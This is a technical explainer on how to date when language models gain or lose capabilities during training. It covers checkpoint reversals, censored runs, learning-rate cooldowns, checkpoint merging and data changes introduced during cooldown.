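A drop in score after a capability appears could be noise or a real loss of the capability. Wen and colleagues found drops far too large to be sampling error in two families of open models, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). They designed six tests in which a misleading pattern points to a wrong answer.

| Test | Misleading pattern | What the right answer requires |
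|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | The usual meaning of "positive" and "negative" | Following examples that label praise as negative |
| Repeated answers | Every example has the same answer | Solving the new problem |
| Successive answers | The answers to the examples count upwards | Solving the new problem |
| Surprising truths | Some true claims sound false, and some false ones sound true | Judging what is true |
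| Trick questions | A quick, intuitive answer | Working the problem out |
| Hidden identity | A long list of seemingly unconnected facts about one person | Working out who the person is and answering as them |

One of the successive-answer tests gives the model 32 arithmetic examples whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, then poses a problem such as 68 − 62. Continuing the pattern would give 33, but the right answer is 6. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The test has 494 questions, so the standard error at 81% is under two points.

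Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **General test noise.** Scores on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematics problems and general knowledge, stayed stable over the same checkpoints.
- **Choice of score.** The swings remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.
- **Instability from step to step.** They trained a checkpoint for one more step, with various batch sizes and learning rates, and its answer probabilities barely changed.
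- **Fluctuation around a stable average.** They merged five consecutive checkpoints by averaging their parameters, a method that researchers also use to imitate a cooldown. This reduced the swings on the successive-answer tests but did not remove them.

The third check rules out a model that flips at almost every step, but it doesn't show whether the switch takes a few steps or most of the 20 billion tokens between checkpoints.

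Evidence from the hidden-identity test is weaker because there are only five questions per person. Scores on its harder questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints, but a change on a single question can move the score by 20 points. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each question, which reduces prediction noise but not the data noise from having so few questions.

Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow patterns compete for limited capacity in the model, and that recent training data determines which one prevails. In a small follow-up experiment, they continued training an Olmo 3 checkpoint on data from parts of the original run that had favoured either general methods or shallow patterns. Each selection kept the model's behaviour stable in the expected direction, while behaviour kept fluctuating with randomly chosen data. If this explanation is right,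 the data just before a reversal is worth examining even late in a run.

These results may not apply to ordinary capabilities. The tests put two answers in direct competition, so a small shift in the balance between them can change nearly every answer at once. Most tests aren't built this way, and the ordinary datasets showed no comparable swings. After 2.19 trillion tokens, the model could probably still subtract, but it had stopped doing so when the examples suggested counting instead.

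The failures also depended on the dataset. On the flipped-label test, scores for two collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores for judging sentiment and for sorting texts by topic were almost unrelated. But scores on paraphrased versions of the same dataset moved closely together, which is further evidence that the swings are real. The study shows that such behaviours can come and go after trillions of tokens of training, but it gives little reason to expect the same of every capability.

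A model's answers to individual questions can change even when its average score is steady. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that during fine-tuning, models switched between right and wrong answers to the same question even as their overall scores improved. Such switches are more likely to distort the date in a study that tracks success on a single prompt than in one that uses a large test.

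### How skipping checkpoints changes the story

If Wen and colleagues had tested only every second checkpoint, they might have seen 81% followed by 81.7% and concluded that nothing had changed. If they had started one checkpoint later, they would have seen the 0% but not the high scores before and after it.

An invented run of 15 checkpoints shows how much can depend on this choice. The results are F F P F P P F P P F P P F P P, where P is a pass and F is a fail.

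| Checkpoints tested | Results | First pass | Apparent history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | As above | 3 | Gained, then lost and regained four times |
| Every second, from 1 | F P P F P P F P | 3 | Gained, then lost and regained twice |
| Every second, from 2 | F F P P F P P | 6 | Gained, then lost and regained once |
| Every fifth, from 1 | F P P | 6 | Gained once and kept |
| Every fifth, from 2 | F F P | 12 | Gained late |
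| Every fifth, from 3 | P P F | 3 | Present from the start, then lost |
| Every fifth, from 4 | F P P | 9 | Gained once and kept |
| Every fifth, from 5 | P F P | 5 | Present from the start, then lost and regained |

A rule that requires three passes in a row would find no capability in the full set, although nine of the 15 checkpoints pass. Smoothing causes a similar problem. The three Olmo 3 scores average 54%, which suggests a mediocre model, although each score was either high or very low.

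### Capabilities that disappear for good

Some capability losses persist. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained small models with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether they matched pronouns to names. Given "Sue cried because", a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "she" than to "he". One model scored 94% by step 925 but close to zero by step 3,500, though the training data had not changed. It still favored "he" after "Tom cried because".

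Li and Sreedhar attribute the loss to competition from "he", which is more common in the web text overall. In the two runs where they could measure the preference reliably, the model began to favor "he" over "she" on average within 100 steps of the fall in accuracy. They also tested public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All of them learned the rule early, but those with fewer than 410 million parameters then lost it, and the smallest model's accuracy fell furthest.

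A single onset cannot describe a capability that comes and goes, so Li and Sreedhar classified whole runs by criteria they had fixed in advance. They averaged accuracy over three checkpoints at a time. They counted a rule as "emerged" if this average ever reached 80%, and as then lost if the final score was 60% or lower. If the average still varied by 20 points or more near the end, they called the run unstable and did not assign a final state.

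Separating the first success from the final state can change which training method looks better. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained small models of two designs on modular arithmetic, a standard one and one that keeps the models' internal vectors at a fixed length. These are the results for 25 two-layer models of each design, with 95% accuracy as the threshold.

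| Outcome | Standard design | Fixed-length design |
|---|---|---|
| Average first success (epochs) | 18,368 | 1,608 |
| Runs that later fell to 95% or below | 22 | 7 |
| Runs above 95% at the end | 23 | 20 |

Runs with the fixed-length design learned much earlier and fell back below the threshold less often, but 20 of them finished above it, compared with 23 for the other design. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Hampton and colleagues tested on every held-out problem, so random variation in the choice of questions did not cause the drops. Some drops may be trivial, however, because a dip from 95.1% to 94.9% counts as one.

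### What binary search assumes

Baherwani and colleagues used a binary search to find the onset of a capability. They first tested the final checkpoint. If it passed, they tested one near the middle of the run, then searched the earlier half after a pass or the later half after a fail, and continued until two neighbouring checkpoints remained. This method is sure to find the onset only if the model never loses the capability after gaining it. They checked this condition for their tasks, which included copying a string and completing a numbered list.

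If the model does lose the capability, the search still ends at a failed checkpoint followed by one that passed, but this may not be the first such pair. In the invented run, a search that starts from checkpoints 1 and 15 tests checkpoints 8, 4, 6 and 5 and reports an onset at checkpoint 5, although the model first passed at checkpoint 3. The results don't show this error, because the search skips the checkpoints that would reveal it.

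Starting from the final checkpoint also risks missing a capability if that checkpoint fails the test. If the invented run had stopped at checkpoint 13, which fails, the method would have recorded that the capability never emerged, despite seven earlier passes. It would also miss the pronoun rule in the small Pythia models that learned it and then lost it.

A search may misdate copying too. Howe found that the induction score of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, or about step 32,000. With a threshold of 0.5, a search that tested a checkpoint with the lower score would look only later in the run and miss the real onset near step 1,000. This doesn't contradict Baherwani and colleagues' check, because the induction score measures the attention of a single head, and a model might still complete their string correctly after that head has weakened.

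Researchers can test the assumption that a model keeps a capability once it appears by sampling checkpoints after the reported onset. If the capability is missing from 10% of the later checkpoints, testing 20 of them at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one failure. The same test would probably miss a loss that affects only one checkpoint in a hundred, so a claim that a model never lost a capability requires testing every later checkpoint.

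### Runs that end before onset

If a run ends before the capability appears, it gives only a lower limit on when the capability would appear. The survey *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) calls this right-censoring. Leaving such runs out makes learning look faster than it is, as in Dong's experiments.

In Hampton and colleagues' experiments with one-layer models, only 8 of 25 runs with the standard design reached 95% accuracy within 50,000 epochs, taking 37,350 epochs on average. Counting each of the other 17 as 50,000 raises the average to 45,952, but this still underestimates the true average onset because those runs would have needed longer. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) likewise notes that treating programs stopped at a time limit as if they had finished at that limit biases the estimates downwards. Hampton and colleagues accurately present 45,952 as an average restricted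 to the first 50,000 epochs.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) excludes unsuccessful runs from its average delays but reports how many runs succeeded. Readers need that count, especially with only three to five runs per setting. Without it, a method that succeeds quickly once and fails four times could look better than one that succeeds more slowly every time.

If all runs stop at the same step, researchers can simply report the share that had learned by each point. When they stop at different steps, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to logic-solving programs, uses each run for as long as it lasted:

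S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all onset times tᵢ up to t.

S(t) is the estimated share of runs still without the capability at step t, dᵢ is the number of runs that gained it at step tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still running without it just before tᵢ.

Suppose five runs begin. One gains the capability at step 20,000, one stops without it at step 30,000, one gains it at step 40,000, and two stop without it at step 50,000. At step 20,000, one of the five runs gains the capability, so S, the estimated share of runs still without it, is 4/5. At step 40,000, one of the three remaining runs gains it, so S falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53%. An estimated 47% of runs therefore gain the capability by step 40,000. Counting two successes out of five would give 40%, because it treats the run that stopped at step 30,000 as if researchers had watched it fail for another 10,000 steps.

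This estimator assumes that the decision to stop a run did not depend on how close the model was to learning the capability. If developers abandon runs that look unpromising, this assumption is false, and the remaining runs will make learning look faster than it is.

No estimator can determine from a failed run whether more training would have helped. Howe distinguishes runs that need more training from runs that cannot learn the capability, and deliberately trained two groups of the second kind. One group had one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads because these need a head in an earlier layer. The other was trained on text without repetition, where induction heads would not improve predictions. Ten times as much training would not have produced an onset in either group. A study with many unsuccessful runs should therefore report the share that learned the capability by the last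 step tested and avoid extrapolating a date for the rest.

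## Correcting for the learning rate at each checkpoint

A run can also seem to end without a capability because its learning rate was still high at the last checkpoint. Scores tend to rise when developers lower the rate, so a capability that scored just below a threshold may seem to appear during this cooldown.

### Three schedules

After warmup, a constant schedule keeps the rate at its peak. A cosine schedule lowers it throughout the rest of the run, following half a wave:

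η(t) = η_peak × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2,

where η(t) is the learning rate at step t and T is the planned length of the run. Developers of language models typically stop at a tenth of the peak instead of zero. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a cooldown at the end. The table shows the rate as a share of its peak, ignoring warmup.

| Share of run completed | Constant | Cosine, ending at a tenth | Warmup-stable-decay, 20% cooldown |
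|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 12% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% |

Two checkpoints taken while the learning rate is constant differ only in how much training they have had. Under a cosine schedule, any two checkpoints after warmup also differ in learning rate, so comparing their scores alone is not enough to separate the effect of more training from the effect of the learning rate.

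Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, trained models with cosine schedules of several lengths. At each step count they compared, the best model came from the run whose schedule ended at that step. Longer runs had seen the same amount of text by then, but their learning rates were still higher and their predictions were worse. A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run therefore understates what a model can learn from that amount of text.

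### How jitter raises the loss

The simplest case has one parameter, x, and a loss of ½ax². The best value of x is zero, and a measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. Each batch of data gives a noisy estimate of the slope: the true slope, ax, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. One update is

x_new = x − η(ax + error).

The slope pulls x towards zero, while the errors keep knocking it away. If V is the variance of x around zero, then after one update

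V_new = (1 − ηa)²V + η²σ².

At a constant rate, V eventually stops changing. Setting V_new equal to V gives V = ησ² / (a(2 − ηa)). The average excess loss is ½aV, or

ησ² / (2(2 − ηa)) ≈ ησ²/4 when ηa is small.

The excess loss from this jitter is therefore roughly proportional to the learning rate. With a and σ both equal to 1, the excess loss is 0.0263 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at a rate of 0.01, so cutting the rate by a factor of ten removes about 90% of it.

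Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, derive this result and a similar one for a simplified form of Adam, the method that most language-model developers use to compute updates. They then trained a small GPT-2 model for 10,000 steps, with a peak rate of 0.0006 and a cooldown over the last 1,000 steps to various final rates. At the higher final rates, the loss followed a straight line:

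loss = 3.145 + 110 × final learning rate.

By this formula, keeping the learning rate at its peak until the end of training would add 0.066 nats to the loss, lowering the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 6%.

The lowest loss came at a final rate of about 0.00005, and lower final rates raised it. Jitter dies down more slowly at a low rate, so a very quick cooldown leaves some of it behind. After a sudden cut to rate η, the jitter's excess above its new level is multiplied by about e^(−2aη) at each step. With a = 1 and η = 0.01, 90% of the excess is gone after 115 steps. In a direction a hundred times less steep, that takes about 11,500 steps.

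### The river valley account

A real model keeps learning while it jitters. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, picture its loss as a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom. Lasting progress takes the model downstream. Noisy updates meanwhile throw it from one hillside to the other, so its loss stays above the level of the river. Under simplifying assumptions, including a straight river, they prove that the expected loss is approximately

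loss at step t ≈ R(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_t) + cη_t.

R is the height of the river at the point the model has reached, and that point depends on the sum of the learning rates so far. The constant c depends on the noise and the number of steep directions. A high rate carries the model further downstream but also keeps it higher up the hillside, so part of the progress stays hidden until the rate falls.

This account predicts the loss of models whose parameters lie on a straight line between two checkpoints. If both checkpoints come from the part of a run where the learning rate is constant, they should sit on the hillsides, and the models between them should have a lower loss. Wen, Li and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, using checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. When they instead lowered the learning rate over those 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly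 along the line from the first checkpoint to the second. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) reports both patterns in a language model with 160 million parameters and in a small image classifier.

There may be a simpler explanation for the drop during cooldown. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, studied an upper limit on the loss for convex problems, whose loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in. With a well-chosen constant rate, the limit after T steps contains the factor

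√(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1)),

which keeps growing slowly as T increases. A cooldown removes this growth, and the limit then drops in much the same way as real loss curves. The proof covers plain gradient descent on convex losses, while language models use Adam on losses that are not convex. Belloni and colleagues checked how much this mismatch matters. At nearly every point they sampled, the loss behaved in a roughly convex way, and Adam's updates pointed broadly in the same direction as plain gradient steps.

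Under both explanations, a lower learning rate can reduce the loss without a matching gain in what the model has learned. The benefit may differ between capabilities. Wen, Li and colleagues suggest that hard-to-predict tokens produce the steep hillsides, while predictable ones, such as facts, produce the river. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented sentences about the residents of various cities. In some cities almost everyone had the same name, while in others names varied widely. Cooldown reduced the loss more for cities with varied names (a rank correlation of 0.39), and slightly increased it where names were predictable.

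If real tests behave similarly, cooldown may help less on factual questions than the overall loss suggests. Hägele and colleagues also found that some of a billion-parameter model's benchmark scores rose at the start of cooldown while others did not. Researchers therefore can't correct for the learning rate by adding the same number of points to every score.

### How a schedule moves an onset

In the example run, the chance of getting one token right is 0.90 at step 9,000. If a cooldown at that point lifted it to 0.94, exact match on ten-token answers would rise from 35% to 54%, crossing a 50% threshold during the cooldown. At a constant learning rate, exact match would not reach 50% until step 13,900.

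The same assumption shows how much the date can depend on the schedule. Let the example run's curve describe the model at its peak learning rate. A rise from 0.90 to 0.94 multiplies the odds of a right token by 1.74, so let the odds at step t be

(t/1,000) × 1.74^(1 − r),

where r is the current rate as a share of its peak. This leaves out the effect of the rate on how fast the model learns. The table gives exact match on ten-token answers in three 10,000-step runs. The cosine schedule ends at zero, and the warmup-stable-decay schedule has a cooldown over the last 1,000 steps.

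| Step | Constant | Cosine | Warmup-stable-decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 24% | 16% |
| 7,000 | 26% | 41% | 26% |
| 9,000 | 35% | 53% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| Onset at 50% | 13,900, if training continued | 8,300 | 9,700 |

The underlying learning is the same in all three runs by construction. With warmup-stable-decay, the score rises 22 points in the last tenth of training, which looks like a sudden gain. The cosine run ends at the same score but rises only 4 points over that stretch, because its falling learning rate has already removed most of the jitter. The cosine schedule contributes just as much to the final score without producing a visible step.

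A cosine schedule can also hide the fact that a model has stopped learning. If the model had stopped learning at step 5,000, its cosine curve would still have risen from 24% to 34% by the end.

### Checkpoints compared with complete runs

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, compared checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models trained for exactly 20 or 40 billion tokens on a full learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned all of these models for one pass over 100,000 examples, then tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The table shows the share of problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts, and its average accuracy on six language and common-sense tests before fine-tuning.

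| Model | Six tests | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.43% | 17.85% | 15.10% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.07% | 11.44% | 12.64% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.38% | 17.96% | 14.88% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.06% | 9.38% | 8.72% |

On the six tests, the checkpoints scored 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than the complete runs. The complete runs gained 2.95 points when the amount of text doubled, so a checkpoint would need roughly 8% or 9% more text to match them, assuming equal gains per doubling. An onset date based on the checkpoint scores would be late by about that much text.

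The gaps on MATH were larger, and at 40 billion tokens the checkpoint solved about half as many level 1 problems as the model from the complete run. When each model gave one answer per problem, its accuracy was below 4%, and some differences were tiny. For example, the level 1 scores of 2.75% and 2.52% at 20 billion tokens are consistent with 12 and 11 right answers out of 437.

Qi and colleagues attribute the gaps to both the lack of data repetition and the unfinished learning-rate decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rate. Fine-tuning may also have widened or narrowed the differences on MATH.

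NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) tracks the effect through a single, much longer run. The model has 120 billion parameters and trained on 25 trillion tokens. Its learning rate stayed constant until 20 trillion tokens and then fell to a hundredth of its peak. NVIDIA saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and made merged models by averaging the parameters of recent checkpoints over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. During the constant phase, the best of the three merged models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest unmerged checkpoint, averaged over 12 benchmarks. The gap narrowed over the final 5 trillion tokens and had largely closed by the end.

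Taking the best of three merged models favours merging. If the three were equally good and their scores varied independently by half a point, the highest score would be about 0.4 points too high on average. That is probably too little to explain a gap of 2 to 4 points, but choosing one window in advance would make the comparison fairer.

Researchers can convert such a gap into a delay by dividing it by how fast the score is rising. If an average score gains one point per trillion tokens, a 2-to-4-point correction moves the onset 2 to 4 trillion tokens earlier. Early in training, when scores rise quickly, the same correction might hardly change the date.

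### Running cooldown branches

The most direct remedy is to finish the learning rate schedule separately for each checkpoint of interest. Researchers load the checkpoint, continue training while lowering the rate to a fixed final value, and test the resulting model. They then discard this branch, and the main run continues from the original checkpoint at its high rate. Like repeating part of a run, this requires the full saved state, not just the parameters.

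Hägele and colleagues found that extending the cooldown beyond about 20% of all training steps brought little further benefit. In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps, or 5%, nearly matched a full cosine schedule. Wen, Li and colleagues got similar results with cooldowns of 8% to 12%. The number of steps also matters because jitter takes time to settle. A percentage that works late in a run may give too few steps at an early checkpoint.

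All branches need the same cooldown schedule and optimizer settings. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) started from one checkpoint of a 210-million-parameter model and varied how the learning rate fell. Changing the shape of the cooldown affected the final loss about as much as changing some of Adam's settings did.

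For each shape, they also trained the model on the same data in several random orders. Shapes that kept the rate high for longer gave more varied results, while those that lowered it early gave more consistent models that were further from the best solution. Two shapes struck a good balance. One starts at 70% of the constant rate and falls in a straight line, and the other follows

η = η_peak × (1 − √u),

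where u is the share of the cooldown completed. When a branch scores close to the threshold, repeating it with another data order would show whether the result depends on luck.

The final learning rate also affects benchmark scores, and the lowest rate is not always best. When Hägele and colleagues used a cosine schedule that lowered the rate to zero instead of a tenth of its peak, the loss improved, but their billion-parameter model's average benchmark score was slightly lower (45.88 versus 46.26).

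The starting point of a branch can also create a false failure. Training at a high learning rate produces occasional spikes in the loss, and Wen, Li and colleagues found that a cooldown started just after a spike finished with a loss about 0.02 higher. They recommend waiting until the loss settles or starting from a checkpoint before the spike. Otherwise, a capability near its threshold might seem to disappear at one branch and return at the next.

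A cooldown branch also adds training steps. If it starts at step 50,000 and takes 5,000 steps, the resulting model has trained for 55,000 steps, and researchers should report both the starting step and the total. They should also keep the data mixture unchanged, since developers often switch to better data when a cooldown begins.

### Merging checkpoints instead

Merging checkpoints imitates a cooldown without further training. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can work. In a plain average of four consecutive checkpoints, the training before the first checkpoint counts in full because all four include it. The updates between the first and second checkpoints count for three quarters because three of the four include them. The next set counts for half and the last for a quarter. The average therefore gives an update less weight the later it comes, much as a linear cooldown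 would.

Other weights imitate other shapes. If researchers want the updates in interval i to count for wᵢ, with the weights falling from one interval to the next, they give the checkpoint at the end of that interval a weight of

cᵢ = wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁.

The last checkpoint gets the last w, and the first gets the remainder, so that the weights add up to 1. This only approximates a real cooldown, where smaller updates lead to different parameter values and therefore different gradients.

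Averaging n checkpoints with independent jitter divides both the variance and the excess loss by n. Averaging ten would remove 90% of the excess, as much as cutting the learning rate tenfold. The real benefit may be smaller because neighbouring checkpoints share some of their jitter, especially in less steep directions.

Merging even a few checkpoints can help. Within a window of 80 billion tokens, Tian and colleagues measured an average coding-test score of 61.69 with a single checkpoint, 63.59 with two merged, and 64.68 with 16 merged.

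They also compared merging with real cooldowns in a 16.3-billion-parameter model. They started cooldowns of 100 billion tokens at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, and at various points in the run they merged four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens. The merged models scored close to the cooled models. Merging checkpoints from within a cooldown, or cooling a merged model, did not improve the results further, which suggests that both methods remove much the same thing.

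The evidence for merging is less favourable when measured by loss. In a 210-million-parameter model, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging recovered only part of the improvement from a real cooldown. In a later experiment by Tian and colleagues, the merged model had a higher loss than the cooled one (0.697 against 0.675) but a higher best average benchmark score (63.95 against 62.67). Merging may therefore be a better substitute for a cooldown when researchers date a capability by accuracy rather than log-probability.

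Long cooldowns are harder to imitate by merging checkpoints. In further NVIDIA experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, merging did better than a real cooldown of about 500 billion tokens, but not better than cooldowns of 1 or 1.5 trillion. NVIDIA tried only one set of merging weights and one checkpoint spacing, so other choices might do better.

Merging also makes dates less precise. With four equally weighted checkpoints spaced 25 billion tokens apart, the average age of the parameters is 37.5 billion tokens, so a merged model can lag behind the latest checkpoint. If a capability appears suddenly within the window, only some of the averaged checkpoints have it, and the merged model may or may not have it. Researchers should report the whole window, not just its last checkpoint. Scores can still drop after merging, as the reversals in Olmo 3 showed.

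The best window length varies widely. For their small models, Hägele and colleagues got the best results with windows of up to 2,500 steps, or 256 million tokens, which is about a five-hundredth of NVIDIA's shortest window. A window that suits the end of a long run could combine very different models if used near the beginning.

### Running averages and separate runs

Developers can also compute an average as training proceeds. One common method, the exponential moving average, updates a second copy of the parameters at each step:

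average_new = β × average_old + (1 − β) × current parameters,

where β is slightly below 1. This takes little extra computation, but the developers have to choose β before they know what works. Hägele and colleagues got better results by averaging all the parameters within a fixed window of 500 steps, saving each average, and combining neighbouring averages later if a longer window seemed useful. In Tian and colleagues' comparison of merging weights, those that imitated an exponential average also did worse, with an average score of 63.01 against 63.95 for equal weights.

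Averaging parameters can also help with cosine runs. When Hägele and colleagues averaged parameters during a long cosine run, the averaged models had nearly the same loss as models from shorter cosine runs that had finished their schedules. Averaging is therefore useful for studying older public models if their checkpoints are close enough together.

Training a separate model to completion for each date gives the fairest comparison between amounts of training, but it also takes the most computation. Hägele and colleagues estimated that repeating the experiments behind Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how much data models of each size need, would take about 5.59 × 10²³ operations with separate runs, compared with 2.36 × 10²³ using one run per model size with 10% cooldowns. Separate runs also cannot date a capability precisely within one particular run, because onsets vary between runs.

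Suppose researchers want a corrected score every 10,000 steps in a run of 140,000 steps, which makes 14 scores. The table compares what the two methods require when each branch is a tenth as long as the training before it and each merged model combines four checkpoints.

| Method | Extra training | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooldown branches | 105,000 steps | Full saved state and training data | Result depends on the cooldown recipe |
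| Merging | None | Up to 56 saved checkpoints | Imitates long cooldowns less well and blurs dates |
| Running average | None | A second copy of the parameters during training | Developers must set it up in advance |
| Separate full runs | 1,050,000 steps | A new run for each date | Dates belong to different runs |

Researchers can avoid most of the computation that branching requires by first using merged models to find the approximate onset. They then run one branch from L, the last checkpoint whose merged model fails, and another from R, the first whose merged model passes. If the branch from L fails and the one from R passes, both methods place the onset between L and R. If both branches pass, merging dated the onset too late, and researchers need to branch from earlier checkpoints. If both fail, either the merged model passed by chance or the branch recipe was unsuitable, and a second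 set of questions or a longer cooldown can help show which.

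## Finding out whether cooldown revealed or produced a capability

A capability that appears during cooldown has three possible explanations. The model may have had it already, but jitter hid it until the learning rate fell. The lower rate may have let the model learn something it could not learn before. Or the developers may have changed the training data when the cooldown began, and the model learned the capability from the new data.

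The correct date depends on why the capability appeared during the cooldown. If jitter had been hiding it, the onset was before the cooldown, and the training data worth searching is also from before the cooldown. If the model learned it from the new data, the onset was during the cooldown. The onset was also during the cooldown if the lower learning rate made the learning possible, but then a search of the data may find nothing unusual.

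Researchers can test these explanations by continuing training in several ways from a checkpoint saved just before the cooldown. For each explanation, the table shows whether the capability should appear in each case if that explanation alone is true.

| Further training | Jitter hid it | Lower rate allowed learning | New data taught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, constant rate | No | No | No |
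| Old data, falling rate | Yes | Yes | No |
| New data, constant rate | No | No | Yes, though jitter may partly hide it |
| New data, falling rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old data, very short cooldown | Yes | No | No |
| Data without the skill, falling rate | Yes | No | No |

Developers usually introduce new data while lowering the learning rate. All three explanations predict that the capability will appear when both happen together, so we can't tell them apart from an ordinary training run.

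### New data usually arrives with the cooldown

NVIDIA began lowering Nemotron 3 Super's learning rate 80% of the way through its 25 trillion training tokens, and at the same point switched from a broad mixture of data to mostly high-quality sources. Either change could explain a rise in scores over the last 5 trillion tokens. Before the switch, merging checkpoints had raised scores by only 2 to 4 points, so jitter alone is unlikely to explain a much larger gain afterwards.

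Other developers also switch to better data while lowering the learning rate. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a high-quality data phase that coincides with the falling learning rate. *MiniLingua* (2025), which covers a small model for European languages, attributes a sharp drop in loss over the last tenth of training to better data. But the learning rate fell to zero over the same period, which lowers the loss even when the data stay the same.

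*Olmo 3* reports that pretraining lowered the learning rate on a cosine schedule to about a tenth of its peak before midtraining introduced new data. The models follow the same staging as the earlier OLMo 2 models, in which midtraining lowered the rate to zero (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Most of the jitter should have gone by the end of Olmo 3's pretraining, so it is unlikely to explain a large gain during midtraining.

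The developers chose the midtraining data by running short trial cooldowns, typically on 10 billion tokens, half from the dataset being tested and half from web pages. In the trial of one mathematics dataset, scores rose by 38.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 10.4 points on MATH. The developers measured these gains against the model before the trial, so the gains include the effects of the falling learning rate and the extra training.

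For some other datasets, the baseline was an equally long cooldown on web pages alone. Multiple-choice questions based on Reddit discussions raised MMLU scores by 3 points over this baseline. The learning rate fell in the same way in both cooldowns, so it cannot explain the difference, but practice with the multiple-choice format might. The 38-point gain on GSM8K probably also comes mostly from the data, since it is far larger than Nemotron 3 Super's gains from merging. However, that comparison is across different models and tests.

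The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison using Index-1.9B, an open model with 1.9 billion parameters. The model's developers ran two 50,000-step cooldowns from the same checkpoint. Both used a higher share of curated text than earlier training, and one also included 7% instruction data (examples of requests with responses).

| Test | Without instruction data | With 7% instruction data |
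|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 61.61 | 78.86 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

The learning rate fell in the same way in both branches, so these differences come from the instruction data. Scores in both branches also rose sharply once the cooldown began. The cause of that rise is unclear, because the share of curated text increased when the learning rate fell.

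Earlier in the same run, between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, MMLU rose from about 26% to 33% and the Chinese exam set C-Eval from about 27% to 36%, although the learning rate and data mixture stayed the same. The developers could not explain the gains. If they had started the cooldown at 1 trillion tokens, they might well have attributed the gains to it.

Better data late in training does not always raise scores. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes further pretraining of an existing model on English and Indian languages. In a stage called annealing, the model trained on a final 195 billion tokens of higher-quality text at the original sequence length. Average accuracy barely changed, moving from 46.83% to 46.63% on Indian-language tests and rising by 0.4 points in English. The peak learning rate was only 0.00001, so there may have been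 little jitter to remove.

### Evidence that the learning rate changes what a model learns

The idea that a lower learning rate makes new learning possible comes from research on image classifiers. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on an artificial dataset with ten categories. Half of the data contained only simple patterns, 10 per category, and half only complex ones, 100 per category. The researchers trained one network with a rate that fell in steps and others at constant rates. They concluded that a high rate keeps a network from memorizing noise, while lowering the rate helps it learn complex patterns. On their account, complex patterns are learnable only after the rate falls.

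They also argued that jitter could not explain the benefit of a falling learning rate, but their evidence is weaker. When they trained an image classifier on the whole dataset at every step, lowering the rate made almost no difference. But that kind of training has no noise from random batches, so there would be no such jitter to remove.

With random batches, accuracy jumped after the learning rate fell, and no earlier checkpoint had matched the new level. The researchers reasoned that if jitter were the only problem, some earlier checkpoint should have done equally well by luck. But such luck is unlikely when jitter affects many parameters at once. With independent, equal jitter in 1,000 directions, even the best of 1,000 checkpoints would have about 86% of the average excess loss.

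In the same year, Li, Wei and Ma analysed a two-layer network mathematically and found that the initial learning rate affects the order in which it learns different kinds of pattern, and therefore how well it generalizes. Kaichao You and colleagues point out that this analysis depends on a network designed for the purpose.

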